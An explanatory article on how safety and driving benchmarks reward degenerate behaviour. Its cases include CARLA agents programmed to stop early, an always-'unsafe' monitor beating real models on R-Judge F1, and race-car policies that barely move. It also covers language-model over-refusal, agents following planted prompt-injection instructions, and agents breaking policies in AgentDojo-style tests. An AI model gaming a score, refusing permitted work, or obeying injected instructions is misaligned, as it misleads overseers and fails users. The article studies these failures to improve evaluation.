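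Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) worked out the general case in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*. Let *I* be the factor by which infractions shrink the penalty multiplier per kilometre, 0.6 in the example. The score is highest if the car stops −1/ln *I* kilometres from the start, so stopping early raises the score whenever that point comes before the end of the route. For routes of about 10.3 km, this happens if *I* is below 0.907. A car that hits another vehicle more often than about once every five kilometres meets this condition.

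The incentive to stop depends heavily on route length. On a 1.5 km route, a car would gain by stopping only if it had more than 1.3 vehicle collisions per kilometre. On the 150-metre routes of Bench2Drive, another CARLA test, no plausible car would gain. So the same formula can do little harm on short routes but badly distort incentives on long ones.

When CARLA announced version 2.1, the organisers reported that participants had learned over time that they could score higher by ending a route early than by trying to complete it. The organisers complained that these teams were no longer trying to improve their driving software and were instead looking for the best moment to stop.

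Zimmerlin and colleagues were among the teams that did this, and they described it openly. Their agent, TransFuser++, learned to drive by imitating a rule-based expert program. They estimated its *I* at 0.43, which put the best stopping point at 1.18 km. Because that was only an estimate, they programmed the car to set its target speed to zero after 1.5 km. They also measured the effect on 20 validation routes averaging 12.4 km:

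| TransFuser++ | Route completed (%) | Penalty factor | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all towns, keeps driving | 68.5 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Trained on all towns, stops early | 11.5 | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| Test town left out of training, keeps driving | 50.2 | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Test town left out of training, stops early | 10.9 | 0.34 | 3.73 |

CARLA multiplies the two measures on each route before averaging, so the scores aren't the products of the two averages. Stopping early made the first agent's score five times as high without improving its driving.

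The same paper shows that real improvements raised the score much less than stopping early did. Removing redundant training data halved the dataset and raised the score on the official test routes from 5.2 to 5.6. Scores for identical agents could differ by more than 1 point between submissions, so a 0.4-point gain is hard to tell from noise, unlike the gain from stopping early. A team would have done better to tune when its agent stopped than to improve how it drove. Zimmerlin and colleagues wrote that the metric forced participants to stop early to remain competitive.

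They also inferred that every good entry stopped early, "either explicitly or implicitly", because none completed more than about 18% of its routes on average. An entry can stop early without being designed to. The simulator ends a route when an agent takes no action for 180 seconds, so a car that gets stuck behind an obstacle after a kilometre gets the same scoring benefit. CARLA allows 20 submissions a month, so a team could keep whichever version scored best without learning that getting stuck had raised its score. The completion figures are consistent with planning, luck or this kind of selection, so they don't show how many teams stopped early on purpose. The organisers' statement and the Tübingen team's own account establish only that some did.

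CARLA's terms allow the organisers to remove a team for acting against the spirit of the leaderboard. This might deter a team from deliberately programming its car to park, but it doesn't stop a car from parking without being programmed to. The organisers chose to change the scoring formula.

### What the new formula fixes and what it leaves

Version 2.1 took effect in March 2025. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty is now

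*P* = 1/(1 + Σ *c* × number of infractions),

where the sum covers each type of infraction and the coefficient *c* is 1.0 for a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle, 0.6 for a static object, 0.4 for a red light and 0.25 for a stop sign. CARLA's announcement calls the new penalty linear. Strictly, only the denominator is linear, and the penalty is its reciprocal.

Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different fix, the normalised driving score. It multiplies route completion by *I*, the penalty per kilometre, instead of by the penalty accumulated so far. If a car commits infractions at a steady rate, *I* is the same wherever it stops, so its score rises in proportion to the distance it covers. The table shows the scores under all three rules for the car that hits one vehicle per kilometre on a 10 km route.

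| Stops after | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 6.0 | 5.9 | 6 |
| 2 km | **7.2** | 8.3 | 12 |
| 3 km | 6.5 | 9.7 | 18 |
| 5 km | 3.9 | 11.1 | 30 |
| 10 km (finishes) | 0.6 | **12.5** | **60** |

Under both repairs, a car scores higher by finishing the route than by stopping early. With version 2.1, though, the advantage of continuing shrinks as the car goes on, and the whole second half of the route adds only 1.4 points. The normalised score rewards distance much more strongly. In their own tests, Zimmerlin and colleagues made its penalties harsher to keep the numbers in a familiar range. On that version, TransFuser++ scored 4.94 when it kept driving and roughly 2 when it stopped early, the latter estimated by multiplying its average completion by its average *I*. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) adopted the normalised score for long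 routes and kept CARLA's official score for short ones.

The new CARLA formula removes the reward for stopping early, but only if infractions come at a steady rate. Suppose a car has driven 90% of a route cleanly and a difficult junction lies ahead. If it stops, it scores 90. If it goes on and hits one vehicle, it finishes with 100/1.7 = 58.8. Going on raises the expected score only if the chance of that collision is below about 24%. Under version 2.0 the break-even chance was 25%, so the revision barely changes this incentive. The new coefficients reduce the score for a first infraction by nearly the same amount as before. A first collision with a pedestrian still halves the score, and a first collision with a vehicle still takes off about 40%.

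A car can also score higher by stopping early when the road gets worse. If the car in the table has five collisions in the first half of its route, it has 11.1 points at the halfway mark. Six more collisions in the second half would leave it with 11.5 points, but seven would leave it with 10.6, less than if it had parked halfway.

Repeated infractions now lower the score less than they did in version 2.0, where each vehicle collision took 40% off whatever remained. That severity created the incentive to stop, but it also gave even bad drivers a strong reason to avoid the next crash. Now an eleventh vehicle collision lowers the score of a car that finishes the route from 12.5 to 11.5, or by 8%, so an agent that has already hit ten cars gains little by avoiding another.

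The speed rule has a smaller gap. CARLA penalises agents that drive much more slowly than nearby traffic, but it applies the penalty only when the agent completes each quarter of the route, so a car that parks before the end of the first quarter never receives it. An agent that stops moving loses credit for the distance it doesn't cover, but the criteria list no further penalty for stopping.

It is hard to say whether entrants have changed their behaviour. In March 2026, Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues reported in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* that the official test server was inactive. They used the new formula on the public validation routes and let their agents keep driving. TransFuser++ completed 39% of the routes on average and scored 4.4. They also warned that earlier test results for this agent and a rival relied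 on the flawed formula, so differences from scores in older papers may be due to the new scoring.

Koran and colleagues then gave the agent a model that estimates the risk of a collision from recent video. An agent could use this warning to park just before a crash, a tactic that still raises its score, but theirs instead completed more of its routes (42%). Its driving score rose by 14%, while its collisions per kilometre fell by only about 2%, from 1.647 to 1.609. These figures are consistent because the score also reflects other infractions, distance and how the crashes are spread across routes. A reader who saw only the 14% might still expect a much larger drop in collisions.

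### Always answering "unsafe"

The CARLA loophole took some skill to find. On R-Judge, a model can get a respectable score with a single word. The benchmark contains 571 stored records of AI agents at work, and the model under test has to say whether each record shows unsafe behaviour. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran it on models released in 2024 and 2025, 21 of which gave enough readable answers to score. (The rest of their audit concerns how far safety scores track capability, which a later section takes up.)

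R-Judge's headline metric is F1, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are right. Recall is the share of the truly unsafe records that the model catches. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall).

Now consider a program that answers "unsafe" every time without reading the record. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision equals the base rate π, the share of records that really are unsafe. Putting these into the formula gives

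F1 = 2π/(1 + π).

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 1.054/1.527 = 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that this beats five of the 21 real models. Those five scored between 0.30 and 0.57, even though they could all tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree and the program can't.

F1 gives no direct credit for recognising a harmless record. It is twice the number of unsafe records caught, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the misses. A harmless record that the model correctly clears therefore helps the score only by not becoming a false alarm.

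Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity (the share of harmless records that the model correctly clears). The program that flags every record has a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0, so it gets 0.5. A program that always answers "safe" also gets 0.5, and a coin toss gets the same on average. The table compares trivial behaviours with three real models. Recall for the real models, and F1 for two of them, are approximate because they are derived from rounded figures that Wang and colleagues report.

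| | Unsafe records caught (%) | Harmless records cleared (%) | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 100 | 0 | 0.690 | 0.50 |
| Always "safe" | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Coin toss | 50 | 50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 100 | 4 | about 0.70 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | about 39 | 79 | about 0.49 | 0.59 |
| o3-mini | about 55 | 97 | 0.702 | 0.76 |

Llama-3.1-8B and o3-mini have nearly the same F1 score. Yet one flags nearly everything, while the other rarely raises a false alarm but misses almost half of the unsafe records. Someone choosing a monitor for a company's agents would want to know which model does which. A monitor that flagged every action would stop all useful work until somebody switched it off, much as a language model that often refuses harmless requests (over-refusal) drives its users away.

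Missing a danger may well be worse than raising a false alarm, which is one possible defence of F1, but F1's weighting of the two errors isn't based on any judgement about harm. Its floor also depends on the mix of records. Always answering "unsafe" would score 0.947 if 90% of the records were unsafe and 0.18 if 10% were. Balanced accuracy has a fixed floor, but giving both classes equal weight is also a choice. Specificity alone would be no better than F1, since always answering "safe" earns a perfect 1.

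Wang and colleagues don't accuse anyone of gaming R-Judge, and they note that researchers already knew about this weakness in F1. Llama-3.1-8B's results look very much like those of a model that always answers "unsafe", but an over-suspicious model would produce them even if nobody had optimized it for the benchmark. The danger would grow if a developer trained monitors to raise their F1 on records like these. Training could easily improve the score by making a monitor say "unsafe" more often, particularly early on, when it still can't tell safe records from unsafe ones.

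### Race cars that hardly moved

Two 2026 papers on simulated racing show how training can produce a degenerate policy that its designers mistake for safe driving. In *Seeing Before Colliding* (June 2026), Tetteh and Fleming tried to give a race car advance warning of crashes. They used the FormulaOne task from Safety-Gymnasium, in which a car has to pass a series of goals on a walled track with barriers. Each step in contact with an obstacle costs 1, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the cost threshold is 25.

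An ordinary Lagrangian method reacts only after crashes have pushed the cost over the threshold. Tetteh and Fleming added CLIP, an existing vision–language model that measures how well an image matches a written description. At each step, CLIP compared the view of the track with descriptions of good driving and of danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". A match with good driving added a bonus to the reward. The average match with danger, *c̄*, went into the update for the weight on cost:

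λ ← max(0, λ + η₁(J_c − d) + η₂(*c̄* − τ)).

The first two terms are the usual Lagrangian update. The last term was meant to raise the weight before crashes happened, with τ as the level of danger that counts as normal. The full method also had a gate that reduced the bonus when CLIP matched both kinds of description about equally well.

Over five training runs, the full method had a return of 31.8 and a cost of 22.5, and four of the runs stayed within the threshold. PPO-Lagrangian without CLIP had a return of 0.7 and a cost of 55.8. Tetteh and Fleming concluded that only their method combined a substantial return with an acceptable cost in most runs.

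In September, the same two researchers, both at Iowa State University, corrected their result in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026). They found that almost all of the return of 31.8 came from the CLIP bonus. When tested on the racing task alone, the cars earned 0.06, whereas reaching a single goal is worth 10.

The method converts CLIP's match to a scale from 0 to 1, on which an image with no similarity to the descriptions gets 0.5. With a bonus weight of 0.1 and no gate, such an image adds 0.05 to the score per step, or 50 points over 1,000 steps, whatever the car does. Scoring a parked car would have exposed this flaw in June. Logged returns for the ungated versions were about 64, of which about 0.3 came from racing.

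The September paper also measured how far the cars drove. In 1,000 test episodes, covering six methods and 20 training runs in total, no car completed the first of the track's seven stages.

| Method | Distance travelled | Progress towards the goal | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (ignores cost) | 5.69 | 2.29 | 342 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3.47 | 1.05 | 86 |
| CPO | 2.23 | 0.53 | 39 |
| CLIP bonus only | 1.91 | 0.57 | 22 |
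| CLIP bonus and cost term | 2.14 | 0.55 | 23 |
| Full method with gate | 2.31 | 0.40 | 16 |

Across the six methods, average cost correlates almost perfectly with distance (0.98) and progress (0.99). Tetteh and Fleming concluded that lower cost largely reflected less movement and didn't show that control was safer.

Distance travelled doesn't fully explain the differences in cost. PPO and PPO-Lagrangian account for much of the correlation between the two. The other four methods travelled about equally far, but their costs still differ by a factor of 2.5. Dividing cost by distance gives about 7 for the full method, 17 for CPO and 60 for PPO, so the gated cars may have crashed less per metre. But this version of the track concentrates its barriers around the goals, so a car that makes little progress may meet fewer of them. When no method can do a task, there is no good way to tell whether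 a low cost reflects caution or incompetence.

The June paper had described this problem in someone else's method, a PPO-Lagrangian baseline. It dismissed the baseline's low crash rate as "degenerate safety" because the car made almost no progress. In the September tests, the full method scored 0.062 on the task and a closely matched baseline scored 0.055.

CLIP's danger score also didn't provide the supposed early warning, since it did not rise in the 1 to 40 steps before a collision. Removing its term from the update would have changed λ by less than 0.0004 in any run. Results from a second simulator, MetaDrive, are mixed. The share of episodes with a cost above 100 fell from 31.6% to 19.4% in the hardest traffic but rose from 14.0% to 32.7% in the easiest. The improvement may come partly from inactivity, since 28.6% of the CLIP agent's episodes in hard traffic combined zero cost with a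 very low return, against 5.2% for the baseline.

Neither paper suggests that Tetteh and Fleming meant to reward a car for staying put. Their reward function credited every step in which the view looked acceptable, their cost function penalized contact, and driving towards the goals earned little reward and added a lot of cost. The car therefore learned to stay put, and the logged return made this look like skill. Adding a column for distance travelled would have helped, but banning gaming would not have, because nobody was trying to game the scores.

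## How are language models scored on safety and usefulness together?

Refusing to answer is a language model's equivalent of parking the car. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *XSTest* that a model that refuses every prompt would be perfectly harmless and completely useless. A test that counts only harmful answers would give this model a perfect score. Real models can benefit from the same flaw to a lesser degree. The harmfulness scale in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) puts refusals in its lowest category, and Anthropic's Claude models scored low on it partly because they refused more often than the other models.

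Some new rankings still have this problem. In December 2026, Arena, the company that ranks models by users' votes, published its first safety ranking for AI agents. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), Arena gave 15 open-weight models 735 dangerous requests that they ought to refuse, and ran each request five times. The models complied in 15% of runs on average, from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Because the test included no harmless requests, a model that refused everything would have come first with 0%.

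### Pairing harmful requests with harmless ones

XSTest has 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), and 200 unsafe ones that Röttger and colleagues made by changing a few words in the harmless ones. A model that refuses or answers every question therefore fails one of the two sets.

Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6% when run with Meta's original system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the harmless questions and refused all but one of the unsafe ones. A small model from Mistral refused almost no questions, even unsafe ones.

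Meta and Mistral then changed their products. Röttger and colleagues say that Meta removed the system prompt in response to their early results and other criticism, and without it Llama 2 fully refused only 14% of the harmless questions. Mistral, after seeing its model's unsafe answers, added a note that the model was intentionally unmoderated and created a guarded version, which fully refused 9.6% of the harmless questions. This is unusually direct evidence that publishing both results can change what developers do, although it comes from the people who made the test and concerns settings that were easy to change. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which has results for 81 models, marks the test as saturated, meaning that strong models' scores are now too close together to tell them apart.

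In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful prompts in ten categories and rewrote each one as five prompts meant to be harmless. Three other models then voted on whether the results were safe. This produced 80,000 harmless prompts. The team also made a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts that several leading models had refused, and added 600 harmful prompts to catch models that answer everything.

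Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both rates rank the models identically. Most models of that period were safer only because they refused more prompts of both kinds. Successive versions of GPT-3.5 refused fewer of both. The March 2023 version refused 57.4% of the hard harmless prompts, while the January 2024 version refused only 12.7% of them but also just 62% of the harmful ones.

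The hard subset may exaggerate over-refusal. Cui and colleagues estimate that if a tenth of the prompts were harmful before three models voted on their safety, about 1.8% of those accepted as safe would still be harmful. In a set of 80,000, that would be 1,440 prompts, more than the whole hard subset. The hard subset consists of prompts that several models had refused, so it probably contains a higher share of these harmful prompts, and the test may penalise some correct refusals. The three voting models were also among those tested, which Cui and colleagues acknowledge could favour them.

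Newer studies find almost no correlation of this kind across models. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found a correlation of −0.032 between refusing harmless requests and giving unsafe answers to harmful ones. Their results for five models on OR-Bench show how widely the combinations vary:

| Model | Harmless requests refused (%) | Harmful requests answered unsafely (%) |
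|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1 | 0.3 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7 | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3 | 29.7 |

Qwen does well on both measures and Airavata badly on both. But this doesn't show that the trade-off disappeared after 2024, because the two studies measured different things. Cui and colleagues compared two refusal rates. Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe answers, so a model that responds to a harmful request with harmless advice counts as safe without refusing. Several of their models also gave almost no unsafe answers, which leaves little variation to correlate. The two language models they used as judges agreed closely on over-refusal but much less on what was harmful.

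*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) also found no clear relationship across 72 models, with a rank correlation of −0.099. But within families of closely related models, the more cautious versions tended to refuse more harmless instructions. This fits an earlier experiment by Cui and colleagues, who added an instruction to be both helpful and safe. GPT-3.5 then refused about 35% more of the harmful prompts and 55% more of the harmless ones, while Mistral Large refused about 20% and 10% more. Making a given model more cautious usually makes it less useful, but how much less varies a lot between models. A refusal rate alone rewards only more caution, whereas a paired test can reward a developer for reducing this loss of usefulness, as some training methods try to do.

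Some defences are meant to stop people from talking a model out of its refusals. Cui and colleagues note that studies of these defences mainly report how often they work, not how they affect harmless prompts. When the team tested several defences on OR-Bench, most blocked more harmful prompts and also more harmless ones.

### Turning two rates into one ranking

A paired test prevents gaming only if the ranking uses both results. Scale Labs' *Fortress*, a benchmark on threats to national security and public safety, pairs each of its 500 public adversarial prompts with a harmless one on a similar topic. It gives each model a risk score from 0 to 100 and an over-refusal score, then ranks by risk alone and puts over-refusal in brackets. A model that refused everything would therefore come first. The last column below is an invented alternative that adds the two scores.

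| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal (%) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | **12.96** | 21.07 | 34.03 |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 | 23.43 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 18.06 | 5.24 | **23.30** |
| o1 | 19.38 | 5.05 | 24.43 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 | 74.88 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest risk score of the 26 models in the full table and the highest over-refusal. It would rank ninth by the sum of the two scores. These models are old, and by October 2026 the lowest risk score on the leaderboard was 5.78. The choice of ranking rule matters just as much for new models.

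Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched a safety index on December 1. The index is a weighted mean of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. It combines the two rates because otherwise a model that refused everything would get the highest score. Refusing harmful requests gets more weight because the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns.

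A weighted mean reduces the reward for refusing everything but doesn't necessarily remove it. Suppose a score averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, with the first counting double. A model that refuses everything then scores 67, while one that answers every harmless request and refuses 45% of the harmful ones scores 63. That ranking is defensible if the harms are severe enough, but the higher-scoring model would be useless to a customer.

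Some papers instead use F1, which a program that always answers "unsafe" could exploit on R-Judge. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) combines the two refusal rates into an F1 score because they move in opposite directions, which makes methods hard to compare. Its test uses 500 harmless requests and all 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT. On this test, refusing every request gives an F1 of 0.56, and answering every request gives 0.

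Youden's J is the refusal rate on requests that a model should refuse minus the refusal rate on those it should answer, so a model that refuses everything and a model that answers everything both score 0. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare 19 models on protein-design questions. The questions come in sets of three that describe the same task but involve targets of increasing biological risk, for example a human protein, a tuberculosis protein and a bacterial toxin.

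Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% on the same prompts. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at spotting the riskiest requests. Refusal rate would therefore have been a misleading measure of safety for both models.

J still depends on someone deciding which requests deserve a refusal. Weidener and colleagues describe their prompts as legitimate research, and a scientist might want a protein that neutralises a toxin by binding to it. A high J on these questions therefore shows that a model reacts to risk, but not that its refusals were right. J also doesn't measure partial help, because it is based on counts of refusals. Nine of 18 models often hedged on the riskiest questions and then helped anyway.

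A score may reflect the service a model runs on rather than the model itself. Nearly all of the Claude models' refusals carried the same reason code, which Weidener and colleagues read as a sign that the refusals came from Anthropic's service and not from case-by-case reasoning by the model. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without safety filters. This is realistic, because someone who downloads a model can leave the filters out, but a gap between two scores may then come from the filters and not from how the models were trained.

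### Agents that have to finish a task

An agent that books travel or edits files can do harm while completing its task, so a refusal rate covers only part of the problem. AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), tests agents on everyday office, travel and banking tasks. In some runs, the material that the agent reads contains instructions planted by an outsider. AgentDojo reports three results separately:

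- task success when there is no attack;
- task success under attack, which requires finishing the user's task without harmful side effects;
- attack success, the share of cases in which the agent does what the outsider wanted.

An agent that does nothing scores zero on all three measures, which is the best possible score for attack success and the worst for the other two.

ST-WebAgentBench (Levy et al., 2024) tests agents on business websites and gives each task a set of policies, such as asking the user before deleting a record. Its main measure, completion under policy, counts a task as complete only if the agent finishes it without breaking any policy. For the three agents in the original study, this rate was on average less than two-thirds of the ordinary completion rate.

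These two formats can rank the same agents in opposite orders. Suppose two agents, Swift and Steady, each attempt 100 tasks with and without planted instructions. Swift works quickly and often skips the confirmation step. Steady asks first but gets stuck more often.

| | Swift | Steady |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished, no attack | **90** | 70 |
| Tasks finished, under attack | **75** | 60 |
| Attacks that succeed (lower is better) | **5** | 10 |
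| Finished tasks in which the agent broke a policy, no attack | 40 | **5** |
| Completion under policy | 50 | **65** |

Swift does better on all three AgentDojo measures, but Steady scores higher on completion under policy. AgentDojo's attack column records only whether an outsider misdirected the agent, so it leaves out the 40 tasks in which Swift broke a policy without outside influence. Completion under policy counts those breaches, but it can't show that Steady is easier to misdirect when the runs contain no planted instructions.

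Completion under policy also gives every failure a score of zero, whether the agent broke three policies before failing or stopped to ask for help. A developer can raise the score by making an agent finish more tasks without breaking policies, but not by making its failures less harmful. ST-WebAgentBench reports a separate risk ratio for policy breaches, which fills this gap if people read it.

### Ranking models on many values at once

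Safety and usefulness are two of many things people may want from a model. HELM, which Liang and colleagues at Stanford introduced in 2022, tests models on scenarios such as answering questions or summarising news. Where possible, it reports seven measures for each of its 16 core scenarios: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. It ranks models separately on each measure, by how often each model beats the others across scenarios. HELM doesn't combine the measures into an overall score, so readers have to decide how much each one matters.

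Stanford later published a separate safety leaderboard, *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), which tested 24 models on five safety benchmarks, including XSTest. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues argued that developers reported capability in a fairly standard way but chose their own narrow sets of safety tests. They cited a finding that only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. If developers can choose which safety tests to report, poor results may never appear in any table, whether or not it combines safety with capability.

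Dynaboard, by Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), combines a model's accuracy, speed, memory use, robustness and fairness into a single score, the Dynascore. Users can set the weight of each measure, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had argued for a year earlier. Robustness here means giving the same answer when a text contains typing errors, and fairness means giving the same answer when, for example, the gender of a person in the text is changed.

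A point of fairness isn't obviously worth a point of accuracy, so Dynaboard first estimates an exchange rate from the models on the leaderboard. It sorts them by accuracy, divides the change in fairness between neighbouring models by the change in accuracy, and averages the results without regard to sign. Dividing each model's fairness by this rate converts it into units of accuracy. The score is then

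Dynascore = Σ *w*ᵢ × *M*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ,

where *M*ᵢ is the model's result on measure *i*, *r*ᵢ is the exchange rate (1 for accuracy itself) and *w*ᵢ is the weight.

This invented example uses only accuracy, robustness and fairness. From model A to model B, accuracy rises by 4 points and robustness falls by 4, a rate of 1 point of robustness lost per point of accuracy gained. From B to C, accuracy rises by 2 points and robustness falls by 1, a rate of 0.5. The average rate for robustness is 0.75, and the same calculation gives 1.75 for fairness. The last three columns each give accuracy a different weight and split the remaining weight equally between robustness and fairness.

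| Model | Accuracy | Robustness | Fairness | Accuracy weight 20% | Accuracy weight 50% | Accuracy weight 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 90 | **73.9** | 76.2 | 78.5 |
| B | 84 | 66 | 88 | 72.1 | **76.6** | 81.0 |
| C | 86 | 65 | 82 | 70.6 | 76.4 | **82.2** |

Each model ranks first at one of the three weights. By default, Dynaboard gives accuracy half the weight and splits the other half among the remaining measures, but any reader can change the weights and see a new ranking. The default probably matters most, because a developer who wants to announce a first place needs a ranking that other people will also see.

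Readers can't set the exchange rates, which depend on the models on the leaderboard. In the example, fairness varies a lot relative to accuracy, so a point of fairness is worth only 0.57 points of accuracy. If developers neglect fairness and their fairness results vary even more, the formula gives fairness even less weight. The formula measures the trade-offs that existing models make, which may differ from those that users, or people harmed by a biased system, would accept. Adding a model can also change the exchange rates, and with them the ranking of models whose results haven't changed.

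### Keeping the rankings apart

The Center for AI Safety took the opposite approach with the AI Dashboard that it launched in November 2025, which has separate rankings for text, vision and risk. The risk ranking averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. They measure:

- how useful a model is for answering biology questions that could also help someone cause harm;
- how well it resists attempts to get around its safeguards;
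- how overconfident it is on difficult academic questions;
- how easily pressure leads it to give false answers;
- how often it deceives or exploits others in text-based scenarios;
- how often it takes harmful actions in text adventure games.

At launch, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best risk score, 33.6, and averaged second place on the two capability lists. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on both capability lists but ninth on risk. If the dashboard had averaged everything together, Gemini's capability rankings could have made up for its risk ranking.

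Those ranks are out of date, since both companies have released several newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* offers a more recent comparison, but it publishes only safety results. In November 2026, single attempts to get around a model's safeguards against chemical misuse succeeded 5.7% of the time with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The tracker reports each kind of hazard separately, so a good result on one can't hide a bad result on another.

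The dashboard's risk score lets a model that is 20 points worse at resisting misuse make up the difference by being 20 points less overconfident on exam questions, though few people would consider that a fair exchange. None of the six tests checks for over-refusal.

Results on different safety tests often differ enough to make such averages misleading. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B ranked first on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, but second to last on InjecAgent, which tests whether it follows planted instructions. An average of the two would wrongly suggest that the model was middling on both. Even a model's refusal rate on a single benchmark can hide differences between groups of prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall on one benchmark but 16.3%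 of those that mentioned Jewish people.

### Should the scores be merged?

The practical argument for merging safety and usefulness into one score is that people overlook separate safety scores. In October 2026, Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* page showed 19 rankings and listed Fortress, a safety benchmark, last, after those for coding, finance and spoken dialogue. A developer can advertise its position on any of the others without mentioning Fortress. If the headline score includes safety, a developer can't quote its capability without it. Artificial Analysis and Ma and colleagues' Dynaboard both use a merged score, but only Dynaboard's includes accuracy. The Artificial Analysis index balances refusals against helpfulness, and a separate index covers general capability.

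The argument for reporting safety and performance separately is that a merged score can let strong performance offset a safety failure. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies and concluded that capability, robust behaviour and openness about governance should be reported as separate layers of evidence. Ray, Achiam and Amodei made a similar argument for constraints in robot training. One example of a merged score is the "risk-to-performance ratio" that the security company CalypsoAI included in its leaderboard of language models, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). With a plain ratio of this kind, a model could become twice as risky and keep its score by performing twice as well.

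Whether better performance can offset a safety failure depends on how the two are combined, not just on whether they are reported as one number or two. Completion under policy is a single number, but it gives no credit for a task that an agent finishes by breaking a policy. The agent can still make up for the breach by completing other tasks. If Swift improved until it finished 95 tasks and broke a policy in 25 of them, it would score 70 and overtake Steady, which broke a policy in only 5. A limit on the total number of breaches, like the cost threshold in Safety Gym, would prevent that.

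The response to XSTest is also a counterexample to the claim that developers ignore separate results. XSTest reports refusals of harmless and unsafe questions separately, and Meta and Mistral each responded to the result that made their model look bad. Those failures were striking and easy to fix, so the two cases are weak evidence about whether a developer would give up capability to improve a safety score that appears in a separate table.

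## Do safety scores measure anything beyond capability?

If a safety score rises with general capability, a laboratory can get the top score by building a more capable model and doing no safety work. Reporting such a score could therefore reduce safety work. The invented research group from the first section put 2 units of effort into safety when the reward was 3 for performance and none for safety. If the field adds an equal reward for a safety score that depends entirely on performance, the effect is the same as doubling the reward for performance, and the group's effort on safety drops to 0.

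*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how many of the common safety benchmarks rise with capability. Safetywashing is their term for presenting a gain in general capability as progress in safety, whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

### Turning many test scores into one capability score

Ren and colleagues first needed a single number for each model's general capability. They collected results for 26 chat models and 27 base models on twelve capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Base models have not yet had the training that turns a model into an assistant. An invented example with five models and three capability tests shows how the method works. Its last two columns are safety tests.

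| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Reading | Capability score | Facts test | Jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 65 | −2.11 | 40 | 90 |
| B | 60 | 20 | 75 | −0.60 | 48 | 50 |
| C | 70 | 40 | 60 | −0.15 | 61 | 62 |
| D | 80 | 50 | 80 | 1.96 | 70 | 81 |
| E | 90 | 30 | 70 | 0.90 | 55 | 70 |

The method first rescales each capability column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a test with widely spread scores doesn't dominate. Model D's scores become 0.71, 1.41 and 1.41. Principal component analysis then finds the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model when the squared weights add up to 1. If B is the rescaled table and PC₁ is the list of weights, the capability score of model *i* is (B·PC₁)ᵢ.

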